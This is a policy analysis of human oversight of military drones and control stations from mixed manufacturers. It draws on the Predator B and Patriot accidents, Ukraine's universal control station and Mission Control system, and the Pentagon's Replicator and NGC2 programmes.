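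The pilot's experience on a related model may have contributed to the mistake. He had 519 hours on the Predator A, whose console had no such lever to match during a transfer, but only 27 on the Predator B, and he had not completed the training modules on handover. The NTSB does not say that old habits caused the mistake, and the pilot said he had been in a hurry. The two models came from the same manufacturer, but they evidently differed enough that a procedure that was safe on one was dangerous on the other.

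The NTSB gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of a required instructor, and listed repeated console failures, poor maintenance procedures and weak supervision as contributing factors. It reported nine console freezes in the three months before the crash in its letter, but 16 since mid-December in its brief. In *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, Carrigan, Long and colleagues found many latent errors that the NTSB report had not addressed.

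After the crash, engineers proposed blocking any transfer while the levers disagreed. This would protect even a pilot who forgot the checklist, but the NTSB could not assess the change because it had not received the design details it requested from the agency and the manufacturer. General Atomics could make this change to its own consoles. If the consoles came from two companies, each console would need to receive the other's settings and interpret them correctly, and STANAG 4586 leaves handover data of this kind to the vehicle's manufacturer.

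### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is an American air-defence system that can fire at aircraft and missiles either automatically or on an operator's order. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft. They hit a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot. Both aircraft were crewed, but the Patriot operators, like drone operators, had to judge within seconds whether an automated system was right.

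A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft are meant to answer automatically, and received no reply. The board thought a power failure had probably disabled the Tornado's equipment. The battery had also not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted type of query. Its own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked a wider picture of the airspace. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

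The shooting down of the F/A-18 involved a different kind of mistake. Patriot had reported an incoming ballistic missile. According to the analyst Paul Scharre in *Army of None* (2018), the officer in charge ordered the launchers made ready but did not order anyone to fire. The system was in automatic firing mode, so it launched as soon as the launchers were ready. This looks like mode confusion, because the officer meant the command as preparation, but in that mode it led to a launch.

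In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the identification system had performed poorly. It also found that Patriot units exchanged too little data with other sensors to build a shared picture of the airspace. The task force criticised a largely automatic way of operating, in which crews had learned to trust the software, and recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

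Excessive trust in automation seems an incomplete explanation for the loss of the Tornado, although people often cite these cases as examples of it. A more sceptical crew would still have had an unanswered query, no view of the wider airspace and a minute to decide, and so little basis for overruling the software. Better data might have saved the Tornado, but would not necessarily have saved the F/A-18 if the officer did not realise that the system was about to fire. Neither connecting systems nor training operators to question them can therefore substitute for the other.

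The Patriot cases are closer to a mixed fleet than Nogales is, in that the missile battery, the aircraft and the communications network were separate systems, and nobody had made sure that they could identify each other at the time. In the Tornado's case, the systems came from two countries. The Patriot cases are still poor evidence about control stations, since no operator was trying to command equipment from several manufacturers.

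### Comparing accidents across different drones

Reviews of many accidents can show whether different interfaces tend to produce different failures. *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (Williams, 2004) reviewed US Army, Navy and Air Force records for the Federal Aviation Administration. It first sorted accidents into human factors, maintenance, aircraft and unknown, and an accident could fall into more than one category.

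Human factors played a part in 21% to 68% of accidents, depending on the aircraft. For most of the aircraft, electrical or mechanical failures caused more accidents than human error did. In a 2005 conference paper on the review, Williams stressed that the systems were very different and led to different kinds of accidents. Williams also concluded that many of the accidents could have been anticipated by analyzing the interfaces and procedures. This supports checking each pair of products before a unit uses them together.

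The percentages are shares of accidents, not rates, so they do not show which interface was most dangerous. Suppose two drones fly the same number of hours and each has 10 accidents involving human factors. The first has five other accidents, and the second, which has a worse engine, has 38. Human factors then account for 67% of the first drone's accidents and 21% of the second's, even though operators made dangerous mistakes equally often with both.

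*Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents* (Williams, 2006) examined flight-control problems involving automation and the transfer of control from one location to another during a flight, as at Nogales. It also examined a problem for pilots who steer by watching the aircraft from outside, which is that the controls do not always match the movement they see. When a drone flies towards its pilot, for example, a right turn looks like a left turn.

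An operator who moves between several drones may have to guard against the errors typical of each one, and may also confuse one drone with another. The reviews support the first concern better, because they compare accidents on different aircraft but do not show how often operators who had switched aircraft made errors that operators of a single model did not.

Reviewers disagree about how often people contribute to accidents. Aviation Today's *Learning from UAV Mishaps* (2005) cites a Defense Department study that found human error in 17% of drone accidents, and others that put the figure between 34% and 51%. A US Air Force study of 221 military accidents from 1994 to 2003 found human factors in 133 (60.2%).

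Part of this spread probably comes from how the reviewers classified accidents. The Nogales accident could accurately be classified under equipment because a console froze, under human error because the pilot skipped a checklist, or under training because nobody had taught him the handover. A database that allows only one cause per accident would hide the mismatch between the levers, whichever cause its editors chose.

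### Accidents without a denominator

The public record of military accidents is thin and uneven. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, added the June capsizing a year after it happened. *Incident 1561* (2026) lists a single press report. The NTSB normally publishes its facts and findings, but it had to omit details of the Predator B's flight authorisation because the border agency had classified the document as security sensitive. Accidents that injure somebody or produce a dramatic video are more likely to become public than a wrong command that an operator corrects in time.

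About 60 Patriot units operated during a campaign in which coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board task force noted that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very small chance of error each time could lead to a death. With so many possible observations, two shootdowns do not show that the system usually misidentified friendly aircraft.

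Drone boats have since moved from tests to operations. By March 2026, GARCs had spent more than 450 hours at sea and covered over 2,200 nautical miles in the war with Iran, according to US military figures in Mail.ru's *США начали использовать беспилотные катера в войне с Ираном*. In July, American forces used Corsairs in an attack on an Iranian naval base, and a GARC took part in a live-fire exercise off Hawaii, as Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026) reports.

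The 450-hour figure does not include a count of faults or near misses. Even if nothing had gone wrong in that time, the rate of serious incidents could still be as high as one every 150 hours, using the usual 95% confidence limit. To find out whether mixing suppliers adds to the risk, the Navy would need to compare incidents per hour on similar missions between boats that run their own builder's software and boats that run another company's.

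## How Ukrainian drone crews work with equipment from many manufacturers

In April 2026, Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, complained of a "zoo" of control stations for fibre-optic drones. Crews at the front were using dozens of models from different manufacturers, and operators had to take three to five of them to their positions. Hubina's *Ukrainian military introduces universal ground station for fibre-optic drones, says defence minister* quotes him as saying that this created an unnecessary burden and left less time for combat missions.

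Fedorov had little reason to play the problem down, since he was announcing a universal station to replace crews' incompatible equipment and had been minister only since January. He did not say how much time crews lost or mention any drone that a crew had failed to stop. His announcement is good evidence that crews carry incompatible equipment, but any effect on oversight is an inference from the extra load and the lost time.

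The variety of equipment reflects how quickly the industry grew. OSW (2025), a Polish research centre, reports that the number of new companies in Ukraine's aircraft industry, which now mostly makes drones, rose from 41 in 2022 to 132 in 2023. Having many suppliers may help an army adapt to its enemy, but crews have to work with the resulting mix of equipment. Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026) reports that fibre-optic drones make up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth.

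### One cable, one station

A fibre-optic drone's cable plugs into the control station and carries both the operator's commands and the drone's video, as *Combined Control of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Under Electronic Warfare Conditions* (2025) explains. For a station to work with another company's drone, their connectors, light wavelengths, command coding and video format must all match. If any of these differs, the operator has no picture or no control. Crews can at least discover such a mismatch before take-off.

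The cable also makes these crews' situation different from the earlier example of one operator with three drones in the air. A pilot who steers by watching the drone's video usually flies one drone at a time, so if it goes the wrong way, the pilot is already holding the right controls. Most of the extra work of using different makers' equipment therefore comes before launch, when the crew has to carry the stations, keep them charged, and choose and set up the right one. The main danger in flight is habit, such as reaching for a switch where another maker's station has it.

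Carrying extra stations on foot is tiring, and Sterz and colleagues point out that exhaustion undermines oversight, so the extra weight could affect oversight indirectly. If each station weighed 3 kg with its battery, an invented figure, a crew with five stations would carry 12 kg more than a crew with one. That is about the weight of five coils of fibre, since a coil with up to 10 km of fibre weighs about 2.3 kg, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Developers Demonstrate Fiber-Optic Drone Control Systems*. Nobody can work out from the number of stations alone how much carrying them would slow a pilot's reactions.

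### Why the analogue station came first

Fedorov said the army used two types of station for these drones, analogue and digital. In small drones, these terms usually describe the video. An analogue camera uses an old television format that most analogue screens and goggles can display. A digital system compresses the picture into data, and the station needs matching software to decode it.

Digital pictures are usually sharper than analogue ones, but coding and decoding can add a delay. If the delay is a tenth of a second and the drone is flying at 20 metres per second, the drone is two metres ahead of the position shown in the picture. A weak analogue signal tends to make the picture noisy, whereas a digital picture may freeze, and a frozen picture of an empty road can look like a live one. A pilot who switches between the two types has to learn different signs of trouble.

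The ministry began with analogue stations because they were the most common and supported most units' operations. They were probably also easier to standardise. If the video already follows a shared format, manufacturers mainly have to agree on the connectors, the optical parts and the coding of commands. Makers of digital systems would also have to agree on how to compress the video, or disclose how their products do it.

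Uriadovyi Kurier, the Ukrainian government's newspaper, reports that ministry staff worked on the problem with manufacturers for several months, setting common technical requirements for analogue stations and producing a prototype close to mass production. Units were due to receive the first samples for combat testing that week. Serhii Sternenko, a well-known volunteer who supplies drones to the army, took part as Fedorov's adviser. He had held that post since Fedorov's appointment (Verzun, 2026, *Ukraine to simplify use of fiber-optic drones on front line*).

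dev.ua's *The Ministry of Defense is preparing a single control station* reports that the ministry expected crews to bring less equipment to their positions and prepare drones for launch more quickly. A new station could achieve both without making it easier to stop a drone. Crews who no longer use separate stations would also lose a reminder of which manufacturer's drone they are flying, so the requirements would need to cover what each switch does and how each drone behaves when its cable breaks.

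The next public statement on the project came from Sternenko in July, when he stepped down as adviser after Fedorov left office. *Sternenko announces he is no longer defence minister’s adviser following Fedorov’s resignation* reports that he listed the standardisation of these stations among his achievements in the role. This was a farewell statement by someone who had helped run the project. He gave no test results and did not say how many units had the station or whether they had stopped carrying the old ones. The change of minister may also have slowed the digital version. Teslova (2026), in *Zelenskyy appoints head of Ukraine's intelligence service as acting defense minister*, reports that President Zelenskyy acknowledged at the time that the ministry and the General Staff had disagreements.

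### How a crew can cope with the mix

The simplest workaround is for the crew to carry every control station. They can then use all their drones, but they have a heavier bag and more procedures to remember.

A crew could instead have each pilot learn one or two types of drone thoroughly, which should reduce mix-ups between controls. But if the only pilot who knows a station is asleep or wounded and a colleague has to take over during a flight, the colleague might be able to steer the drone but not know how to abort an attack.

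Modifying equipment carries a different risk. A technician might fit one company's optical converter to another company's drone so that both work with the same station. The crew then has one less station to carry, but it may be flying a combination that neither manufacturer has tested. If the technician also changes what a switch does, the manual will be wrong, and the next crew to get the drone may not find out until they use the switch.

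Informal training usually covers what pilots do every day. An experienced pilot can show a newcomer how to launch a new model in a few minutes, but may forget to mention a command they last used months ago. Simulators could help. *Ukraine is fielding more drone-hunters than ever* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that a free Ukrainian simulator now includes two interceptor drones, the P1-SUN and the Bullet, so that operators can learn each model before they receive it. To prepare operators for oversight, the simulator would also need to reproduce each drone's emergency controls and faults.

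Manufacturers also offer ways to reduce the number of stations, at least for their own products. The Ukrainian company 3DTech has developed Hydra, a station that it says can control up to five fibre-optic drones. The company says three pilots can work in parallel and quickly switch between drones, and that the next drone can launch about a second after the last (dev.ua, *Ukrainian deftech company has developed a solution*). Units were already using Hydra by September 2026, according to РБК-Україна's interview with 3DTech (2026).

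Hydra saves crews from using several stations, but controlling several drones from one station creates a different problem. With five drones and three pilots, at least two drones have nobody steering them at any moment. This hardly matters if they are waiting on the ground for an ambush. If they are in the air, a pilot who has just switched drones might try to turn one while still controlling another. The pilot could make this mistake even if all five drones came from the same manufacturer.

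An officially approved control station may not work with other companies' drones. In 2026, Ukraine approved Hornet Vision Ctrl, a remote-control system made by Wild Hornets, under NATO codification procedures, which identify and catalogue military supplies. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine approves first NATO-standard drone control system* describes the product as compatible with Wild Hornets' own drones. Despite the "NATO-standard" label, the station probably cannot fly other makers' drones.

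The system does let operators work far from the front, so they don't have to carry several stations to a dangerous position. They might have all the stations on one desk instead, but if they flew several drones at once, they would have to divide their attention between screens, as in the earlier example.

### What Mission Control does

Ukraine has moved faster to unify its drone crews' reports than their control stations. Crews plan and record missions in Mission Control, a module of the military's battlefield management system, DELTA. Each crew enters the type of drone, the launch point, the route and the task, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Mykhailo Fedorov signs order to launch Mission Control*.

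Dashboards show commanders the results within minutes of a crew's entry. Users from battalion level up to the General Staff and the ministry can work from the same data, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Two months since the launch of Mission Control within the DELTA ecosystem*. Access depends on level of command, so a brigade commander sees the brigade's data. Deputy defence minister Yuriy Myronenko told Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine seeks god mode with new control app for drone war*, that the dashboards are meant to show which crews, drones and tactics work best.

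Officials describe using Mission Control for planning, tracking and reporting. None of these functions sends commands to a drone, so Mission Control is not a shared controller for different drones, and the name "God mode" is misleading. If a battalion officer sees in Mission Control that a route crosses the wrong village, the officer still has to contact the crew, and the pilot has to use that drone's own station. A dashboard that updates within minutes is fast enough for planning the next mission but of little use when a drone is 20 seconds from harm.

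Hryfon Zakhid, another Ukrainian app, has a similar limit. *Ukraine’s new Hryfon Zakhid runs the whole drone chain on one screen* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that one operator uses the app to assign targets to drone crews from a tablet. The crews still fly the drones.

Mission Control can nevertheless help with oversight before take-off. Militarnyi's *DELTA Update Will Allow to Plan UAV Crews’ Missions* reports that commanders use Mission Control to divide up areas, plan routes, and coordinate flights with air-defence and jamming units. They can also compare a drone's actual path with its planned route. If two crews are about to send drones through the same area, an officer can change one of the plans so that neither pilot has to react in a hurry.

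It also seems to have saved time. Fedorov said that a unit operating intensively used to spend several hours filling in spreadsheets for two reports that the ministry has now abolished. Crews could use some of that time to rest or practise, although entering each mission also takes time.

### How quickly it spread

Developers had worked on Mission Control for about two years before its official launch, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine Launches Mission Control*. More than 300 units had completed over 200,000 missions with it before the ministry opened it to all DELTA users, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The Mission Control module is now accessible to all DELTA users*. The ministry probably opened it in early 2025. Fedorov signed the launch order at the end of January 2026, and two months later all corps and force groupings were using the system. The ministry said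 that this process typically takes years. The order extended a tool that already worked to the rest of the army, but two months is still fast.

Use then grew quickly, although officials have counted different things at different times:

| Period | What officials counted | Approximate number per day |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Missions | 900 |
| Start of 2026 | Mission results | 6,300 |
| February 2026 | Strikes | 2,800 |
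| Mid-2026 | Missions | 7,000 |
| Mid-2026 | Reports | 33,000 |
| September 2026 | Mission results | 60,000 |

The February figure comes from Ukrinform's *Mission Control system records more than 2,800 strikes per day*. The mid-2026 figures are converted from the weekly totals in *Around 50,000 missions carried out weekly through drone management system, Fedorov says*. The figures for the start of 2026 and for September are converted from monthly totals in РБК-Україна's *Зростання в 9 разів*, which reports that the monthly number of results had grown more than ninefold.

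Crews did not necessarily fly nine times as much. In mid-2026 there were more than four reports for every mission, so the September "results" may be closer to reports than to missions. More units were also using the system, and they may have reported more fully. By 1 October, the total also included almost 168,000 supply missions by ground robots.

### What the records could reveal about mixed equipment

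Mission Control could provide the total number of missions, which the accident reports lack. Before its launch, Ukraine could count confirmed kills but not misses. "We didn't have information about failures," Myronenko told Livingstone. With records of both hits and misses, analysts can calculate how often each type of drone succeeds.

A failed mission doesn't always mean that oversight failed. A drone might miss because of wind, a broken cable, or a pilot who pressed the wrong button on an unfamiliar station. The basic entries that officials describe include the drone type but not the station model or the pilot's experience with it. Adding those two items would make the records more useful for studying mixed equipment.

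If, hypothetically, 40% of missions failed when pilots used a familiar station and 45% failed during their first week on a new one, analysts would need about 1,500 independent missions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Crews were already flying about 7,000 missions a day by mid-2026. Analysts would still have to account for mission difficulty. If the best crews received new stations first and flew the hardest missions with them, analysts who compared only failure rates could mistake the effect of harder missions for an effect of the equipment.

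The incentives may also distort the records. Units earn points for verified kills, and the best performers get priority access to new equipment. Mission Control updates this ranking automatically. Verification should make it hard to invent a kill, but the points system gives units less reason to explain their mistakes carefully. A pilot may exercise oversight well by calling off a doubtful attack and still earn no points for it.

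Outsiders probably can't check this. Myronenko said Ukraine never shares the raw operational data, though it can share trends with close partners. That secrecy is reasonable during a war, since the enemy would learn from the data which drones work. It also means the public mostly hears about totals and successes, which officials have good reason to publicise.

### From steering to supervising

Most of the drones discussed here are uncrewed but not autonomous, because a pilot steers them throughout the flight. The pilot should notice a wrong turn almost immediately. Someone supervising several autonomous drones has to notice it on a display while doing other work, and in Cummings and Mitchell's simulated missions, failure to notice caused the longest delays. Ukrainian pilots' experience therefore probably understates how hard it would be to notice problems with autonomous systems. If each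 autonomous system still came with its own station, crews would also still have to carry the stations, set them up and remember different controls.

What a drone does when it loses its link also matters when a pilot is steering it. If the drone is controlled through a cable and the cable snaps, the pilot loses the video and the controls at the same time. *Combined Control of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Under Electronic Warfare Conditions* proposes a drone that flies out on a cable and returns by radio. Its pilot would need to know which link was active, because jamming can break the radio link but not the cable.

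Drones controlled by satellite also depend on the company that runs the satellite service. In October 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry said that Starlink connections on its drones had improved at speeds of up to 160 km/h, but that SpaceX, which runs Starlink, still imposed a limit of 161 km/h. A pilot who flew too fast could presumably still lose the connection, however good the station and drone, and so would need to know that limit as well as the drone's own settings.

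Software is also taking over parts of the pilot's work. 3DTech says Hydra can detect targets automatically. If another company's detector gives more false alarms, a pilot who uses both has to adjust to the difference, as the volunteers did in Knocton and colleagues' mine-detection experiment. If there is time, the pilot can still look at the video before attacking.

Ukraine's military intelligence service is testing an AI system that is closer to an orchestrator, coordinating sea drones, ground robots and special forces from one command post, according to LB.ua (2026). An operator at that post would not have to carry five control stations. But if the vehicles came from several makers and chose some of their own actions, the operator would have to know how each might respond to the same order, without the constant feedback a pilot gets from steering.

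## Why armed forces keep buying systems that do not work together

Ukraine's crews ended up with a mix of control stations because many new companies were supplying an army at war. The United States had more time, and its officials have known about the problem for years. Reese, who chaired the Pentagon's working group on the subject, wrote in *Developing Common Standards to Improve Interoperability* around 2015 that the US services had bought thousands of uncrewed systems, most with proprietary control systems, whose details only the manufacturer holds or may change.

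At the time, the Army had nearly finished a single controller for all its small drones, and the Pentagon was considering it for small ground robots too. In 2026 the Air Force, Army, Marine Corps and Special Operations Command published notices seeking common controllers, according to Shephard Media's *US military seeks common controllers for drones and robotic systems*. If the services are still looking for much the same product after a decade, engineering is probably not the main obstacle. Because they are searching separately, they could also end up with four different controllers.

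### Replicator

In August 2023, the Pentagon launched Replicator, the programme that bought the GARC drone boats, and gave it two years to field thousands of uncrewed systems. *DOD Replicator Initiative* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that these were to be "attritable", meaning cheap enough that commanders could accept losing some. *Is Replicator Replicable?* (Haley, Harteveldt and Kessler, 2025) lists three aims: to match China's advantage in numbers, to get American manufacturers moving faster, and to change how the Pentagon buys. Making the products work together was not one of these aims, but it soon became a large part of the job.

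The Pentagon's DIU ran the programme, but the services led the buying. Aditi Kumar, DIU's former principal deputy director, defended this arrangement at an event recorded in Brookings' *Replicator and Beyond* (2025). She said that if DIU had done most things itself, the effort would not have lasted or changed the department's culture.

By November 2024, the Army had chosen small drones from Anduril and Performance Drone Works. The Marine Corps was getting an Anduril loitering munition, a weapon that circles until it has a target, to complement one from AeroVironment. The Air Force had prototypes of another aircraft from four companies. In all, more than 30 hardware and software companies had contracts, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks Announces Additional Replicator All-Domain Attritable Autonomous* (2024). Each purchase could make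 sense for the service that wanted it, but a Marine officer choosing a loitering munition had little reason to ask whether it would share a control station with an Army scout drone.

Kumar said DIU's specialists recognised that thousands of pieces of hardware were not much help to a commander who had to coordinate them. DIU therefore held a competition for software that could coordinate hundreds or thousands of drones. Breaking Defense reported that DIU received 165 proposals from 132 companies and chose Anduril, L3Harris and Swarm Aero to build prototypes. DIU's director said his staff were working on the drones, the software, and the necessary training and procedures at the same time (Defense One, 2024). But DIU announced the software winners only nine months before the deadline for fielding the drones.

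In January 2025, two Navy admirals complained publicly about the lack of coordination. "I can't have every fleet commander buying their software or their robot," said Rear Admiral Christopher Sweeney, though he accepted that some separate buying would continue. Rear Admiral Elizabeth Okano blamed the Pentagon's incentives, saying that some managers are judged on cost and schedule and get no credit for working out how to share useful information with another service. Both remarks appear in Breaking Defense's *Military services need to ‘sync up’ Replicator software, Navy official says* (2025).

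DroneXL's *Pentagon AI Drone Program Faces Major Setbacks* (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report of 26 September that the Pentagon had struggled to find software able to control large numbers of drones from different companies. The Journal's unnamed sources said that Anduril's software connected drones from several manufacturers in Project Kahuna, a 2024 exercise in the Pacific, but the drones at times had trouble coordinating and carrying out tasks when the operator could not see them. The sources also said the military had repeatedly changed the software on its GARC drone boats, which added cost and delay.

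"At times" is too vague to show how much worse the mixed group did than a single-company group would have. Still, the Kahuna account is more useful than most criticism of Replicator because it concerns the moment when an operator depends entirely on the software. Defense One (2026) goes further in an opinion article, saying Replicator failed to procure software for commanding large mixed swarms. DIU did pay for prototypes, so a fairer criticism is that it had not obtained a finished product. The Pentagon was still looking for one in January 2026, when it launched the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge.

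Replicator had fielded only hundreds of drones by its deadline. T.S. Allen, a former director of its first phase, told the Brookings audience that thousands more were on contract when he left, and he counted that as a success. He also recalled an Army brigade commander who had found the new drones among his most lethal weapons, but whose staff then spent about an hour listing what still needed fixing.

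Replicator had other difficulties besides mismatched software. Different sources who spoke to The Washington Times (2025) blamed slow contracting, a preference for young companies with unfinished products, wildfires in California, and a new administration that gave the programme low priority. The Pentagon moved all of Replicator to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in 2025.

Haley and colleagues conducted 29 interviews and found that the services resisted most when they learned they would have to fund much of the programme. The services had also received little warning, which delayed their planning for training and procedures. This affects oversight because a fast purchase can put a drone in an operator's hands before anybody has written the emergency drill for it.

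### Cost, schedule and data rights

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, has found that the incentives Okano described exist across much of the Pentagon. GAO's January 2025 report, *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, examined the use of modular open systems. These are weapons made of separate parts that connect through widely supported standards, so that another company can supply a replacement. The Pentagon has encouraged their use for 30 years, and Congress now requires it "to the maximum extent practicable".

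| What GAO looked for | What it found |
|---|---|
| Programmes using the approach to at least some extent | 14 of 20 |
| Programmes with a formal analysis of its costs and benefits | 0 of 20 |
| Offices with a formal process to coordinate it across their programmes | 2 of 9 |

Two missile programmes show that leadership can decide whether a weapon gets an open design. The Navy and Air Force were both adapting the same Navy missile. The Navy's managers decided against an open design because of its near-term cost and schedule, and could not recall whether anyone had analysed the business case. The Air Force's managers also initially proposed to repackage the existing missile, but their leadership rejected the plan and told them to make the missile modular. The managers then requested and received money for the work. They expect the modular design to make development slower and more expensive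 and later upgrades much cheaper, though they have not yet shown that it will.

The Air Force also obtained the data rights it needed, but the Navy did not. Data rights are the buyer's legal rights to use technical information about a product, such as how its parts connect. Suppose an army buys 200 drones without these rights and later wants to operate them from another company's control station. It has to ask the manufacturer for them, and the manufacturer can refuse or charge whatever it likes. The army might have obtained the rights for much less before signing the contract, while several manufacturers were still competing for it.

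A programme to fit a new radar to the B-52 bomber shows why a manager might not pay for an open design. Officials estimated that one would cost $40 million to $60 million, and dropped it because of the cost and the risk of delay. The programme still fell 10 months behind because of test failures and other problems. A manager gets credit now for saving that money, but the cost of harder upgrades may not fall due until several managers later. GAO notes that buying a system may account for only about 30% of its lifetime cost.

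These findings are only indirect evidence about drones. The 20 programmes included missiles, satellites, bombers and a frigate, but no drones, although in 2013 GAO had reported slow progress on open systems for uncrewed aircraft. The auditors were also interested in cheaper upgrades and more competition, and did not ask whether an operator could stop a machine in time. An open design could make stopping it in time harder if the software behind the same screen changes more often, as with the drone wingmen.

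The Pentagon accepted all 14 of GAO's recommendations, but in November 2025 it made speed of delivery the organising principle of its purchasing. Managers under even more pressure to deliver quickly may well put off the work on interfaces again.

### Software that changes faster than standards

Allen said Ukrainian developers were releasing software updates in days or weeks that typically took the Pentagon months or years. Standards committees can be even slower, and years may pass between editions of a standard.

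DIU tried to move faster by buying software separately from hardware, so that more developers could work on it. Haley and colleagues explain that this also makes failures harder to investigate, because the company that built the vehicle and the company that wrote the software each have an incentive to blame the other. Companies that build complete systems argue that the separation works best technically when one vendor controls both parts. They would profit from that arrangement, but the confusion over the GARC that capsized a towboat in 2025 supports their argument.

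Somebody also has to check each new version. The US Army ran into this problem with Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a network that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Anduril had won a $100 million contract to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies. On 5 September 2025, the Army's chief technology officer, Gabriele Chiulli, wrote in an internal memo that the prototype should be treated as "very high risk".

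BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk,’ U.S. army memo* (2025) quotes Chiulli as writing, "We cannot verify that the software itself is secure." The network hosted other companies' applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 high-severity vulnerabilities in its code, and three more each had over 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment. Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, and no log recorded what users did. Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* reports that Chiulli also complained of a rush to add capabilities "without actual oversight or process to do it".

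Chiulli was writing about security, but the missing log is also a problem for oversight. After the capsizing in California, investigators traced the accident partly to one operator's mistaken message. If a network keeps no record of who did what, investigators might never find out which operator sent such a message, or whether an intruder did.

Anduril replied that the memo was an "outdated snapshot" and that it had already addressed the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Chiulli's superior, Leonel Garciga, said the memo was part of a process that had helped the Army rank and reduce the risks. These replies are plausible, since an early prototype can be expected to have faults and a blunt internal memo is a good way to get them fixed. By August 2026 the Army was excluding vendors that could not meet its security requirements,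 according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026).

Even after the prototype is fixed, the Army will still have to check later updates. NGC2 now has more than 60 vendors. If each sent one update every three months, the Army would have to inspect about 240 new versions a year, and also test how they worked together.

### Four remedies

**A standard owned by the government.** On the same panel as the two admirals, Chris Brose, Anduril's chief strategy officer, asked the government to be more assertive. He wanted it to own a reference architecture for the software Replicator was buying, much as the Air Force owns A-GRA for its drone wingmen. His support is notable because Anduril sells its own platform, although a large supplier may also expect to influence the standard.

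A standard is more likely to spread if the buyer insists on it. GAO describes an Air Force office that made one standard mandatory for all its new air-launched weapons, and supplied model contract language and tools for checking compliance. Companies then began to include the standard in bids to the Navy without being asked. The costs of this work are mostly for engineering time, licences and expert staff, which are easy to cut. In its proposed 2025 budget, the Air Force eliminated all future funding for its central work on technical architectures.

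In March 2026, the United States and Britain signed a declaration of intent to set common data standards for counter-drone equipment, and they are using access to customers to get manufacturers to adopt them. The American task force behind the agreement will require the standard for every system that enters its online marketplace, which already listed more than 1,600 systems and components, according to Collins (2026), in *Pentagon, UK MOD to Establish Common Data Standards for Counter-Drone Technologies*. Brigadier General Matt Ross, who leads the task force, said the lack of such standards had been a barrier to integrating advanced equipment. The agreement should make it easier to share data about hostile drones, but it does not settle how an operator stops a friendly one.

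One approach is to put everyone on a single supplier's platform. The Army began NGC2 with rival prototypes from Anduril and Lockheed Martin in two different divisions. In June 2026 it put Anduril in charge of the network's common data layer, in partnership with Palantir, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). Axios describes more than 40 applications in a single interface built around Anduril's Lattice software. This approach is attractive because soldiers can use the product now, without waiting for dozens of companies to agree on a standard, and because one company is responsible for making the parts fit.

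The price is much less clear. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) found that the Army had requested about $3.3 billion for NGC2 in the 2026 financial year but had no estimate of its lifetime cost. Nearly 90% of the request was for communications and computing infrastructure, and software was the smaller part. Equipping one division costs more than $1 billion, though the cost varies with the type of division. The Army hopes to equip 11 divisions by the end of the 2032 financial year, which would cost more than $11 billion at that price.

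Once all those soldiers have trained on one interface, changing supplier would be expensive, which would strengthen the supplier's bargaining position. Army officials say that using several vendors lets them revisit their choices. That will be true only if the Army can move its data and other companies' applications to a competing platform. The Army could test whether it can do this before it equips the remaining divisions.

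The Dutch defence ministry and the company Intelic plan a common platform for drones from different manufacturers, based on Intelic's NEXUS software, which translates between products. According to the Romanian news agency Mediafax, Intelic's chief executive says that Europe has more than 700 drone manufacturers and that the difficulty for armed forces is now making the technology work together rather than getting it. The company also says that Ukrainian forces already use NEXUS in combat.

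Translation can save a lot of work. The force in the earlier example, with four kinds of control station and five kinds of aircraft, had 20 pairings to connect. With a translator in the middle, each product needs only one connection, for a total of nine. The force can also keep drones it has already bought.

However, each connection may need repair whenever the product at the other end changes. Like any common interface, a translator can relay only the functions that manufacturers make available, and it may hide differences between drones. If every Dutch unit came to depend on NEXUS, the ministry would still end up with a single-supplier platform, unless it owned the specifications for the connections.

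Some buyers would accept incompatible systems to get equipment quickly. General David Berger, a former head of the US Marine Corps, told the Brookings audience that troops should get "a 60% solution" as fast as possible and report what works. He was arguing for speed and did not endorse incompatible controllers, but an army that buys promising products as they appear will usually end up with several kinds of controller.

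Buying incompatible systems causes the purchasing office almost no difficulty, but crews need more training, carry more weight and lose time. For this reason Ukraine began work on a universal control station, even though it had gained a great deal from variety. An army could reduce the burden on crews by giving each unit only one or two models. It would still have many suppliers, but few operators would have to learn every model. Units would, however, find it harder to borrow drones or operators from their neighbours.

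### The case for and against standardising

Common controls also shorten training. As a hypothetical example, suppose ten operators each need two days to learn a drone and its station, and their unit has five different models. Training them all takes 100 operator-days. With the same controls on every model, operators would still have to learn how each drone behaves, but if that took half a day for each additional model, the total would fall to 40. Operators would also have fewer old habits to unlearn when a new model arrived.

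The main objection to a standard is that it may slow adaptation. Haley and colleagues cite observers of the war in Ukraine who say that new jamming techniques and other countermeasures can make a drone obsolete in as little as three months. Four years, or sixteen such periods, passed between the editions of STANAG 4586's message volume. A standard that specified a radio link would also have hindered fibre-optic drones, which became popular because they don't need one.

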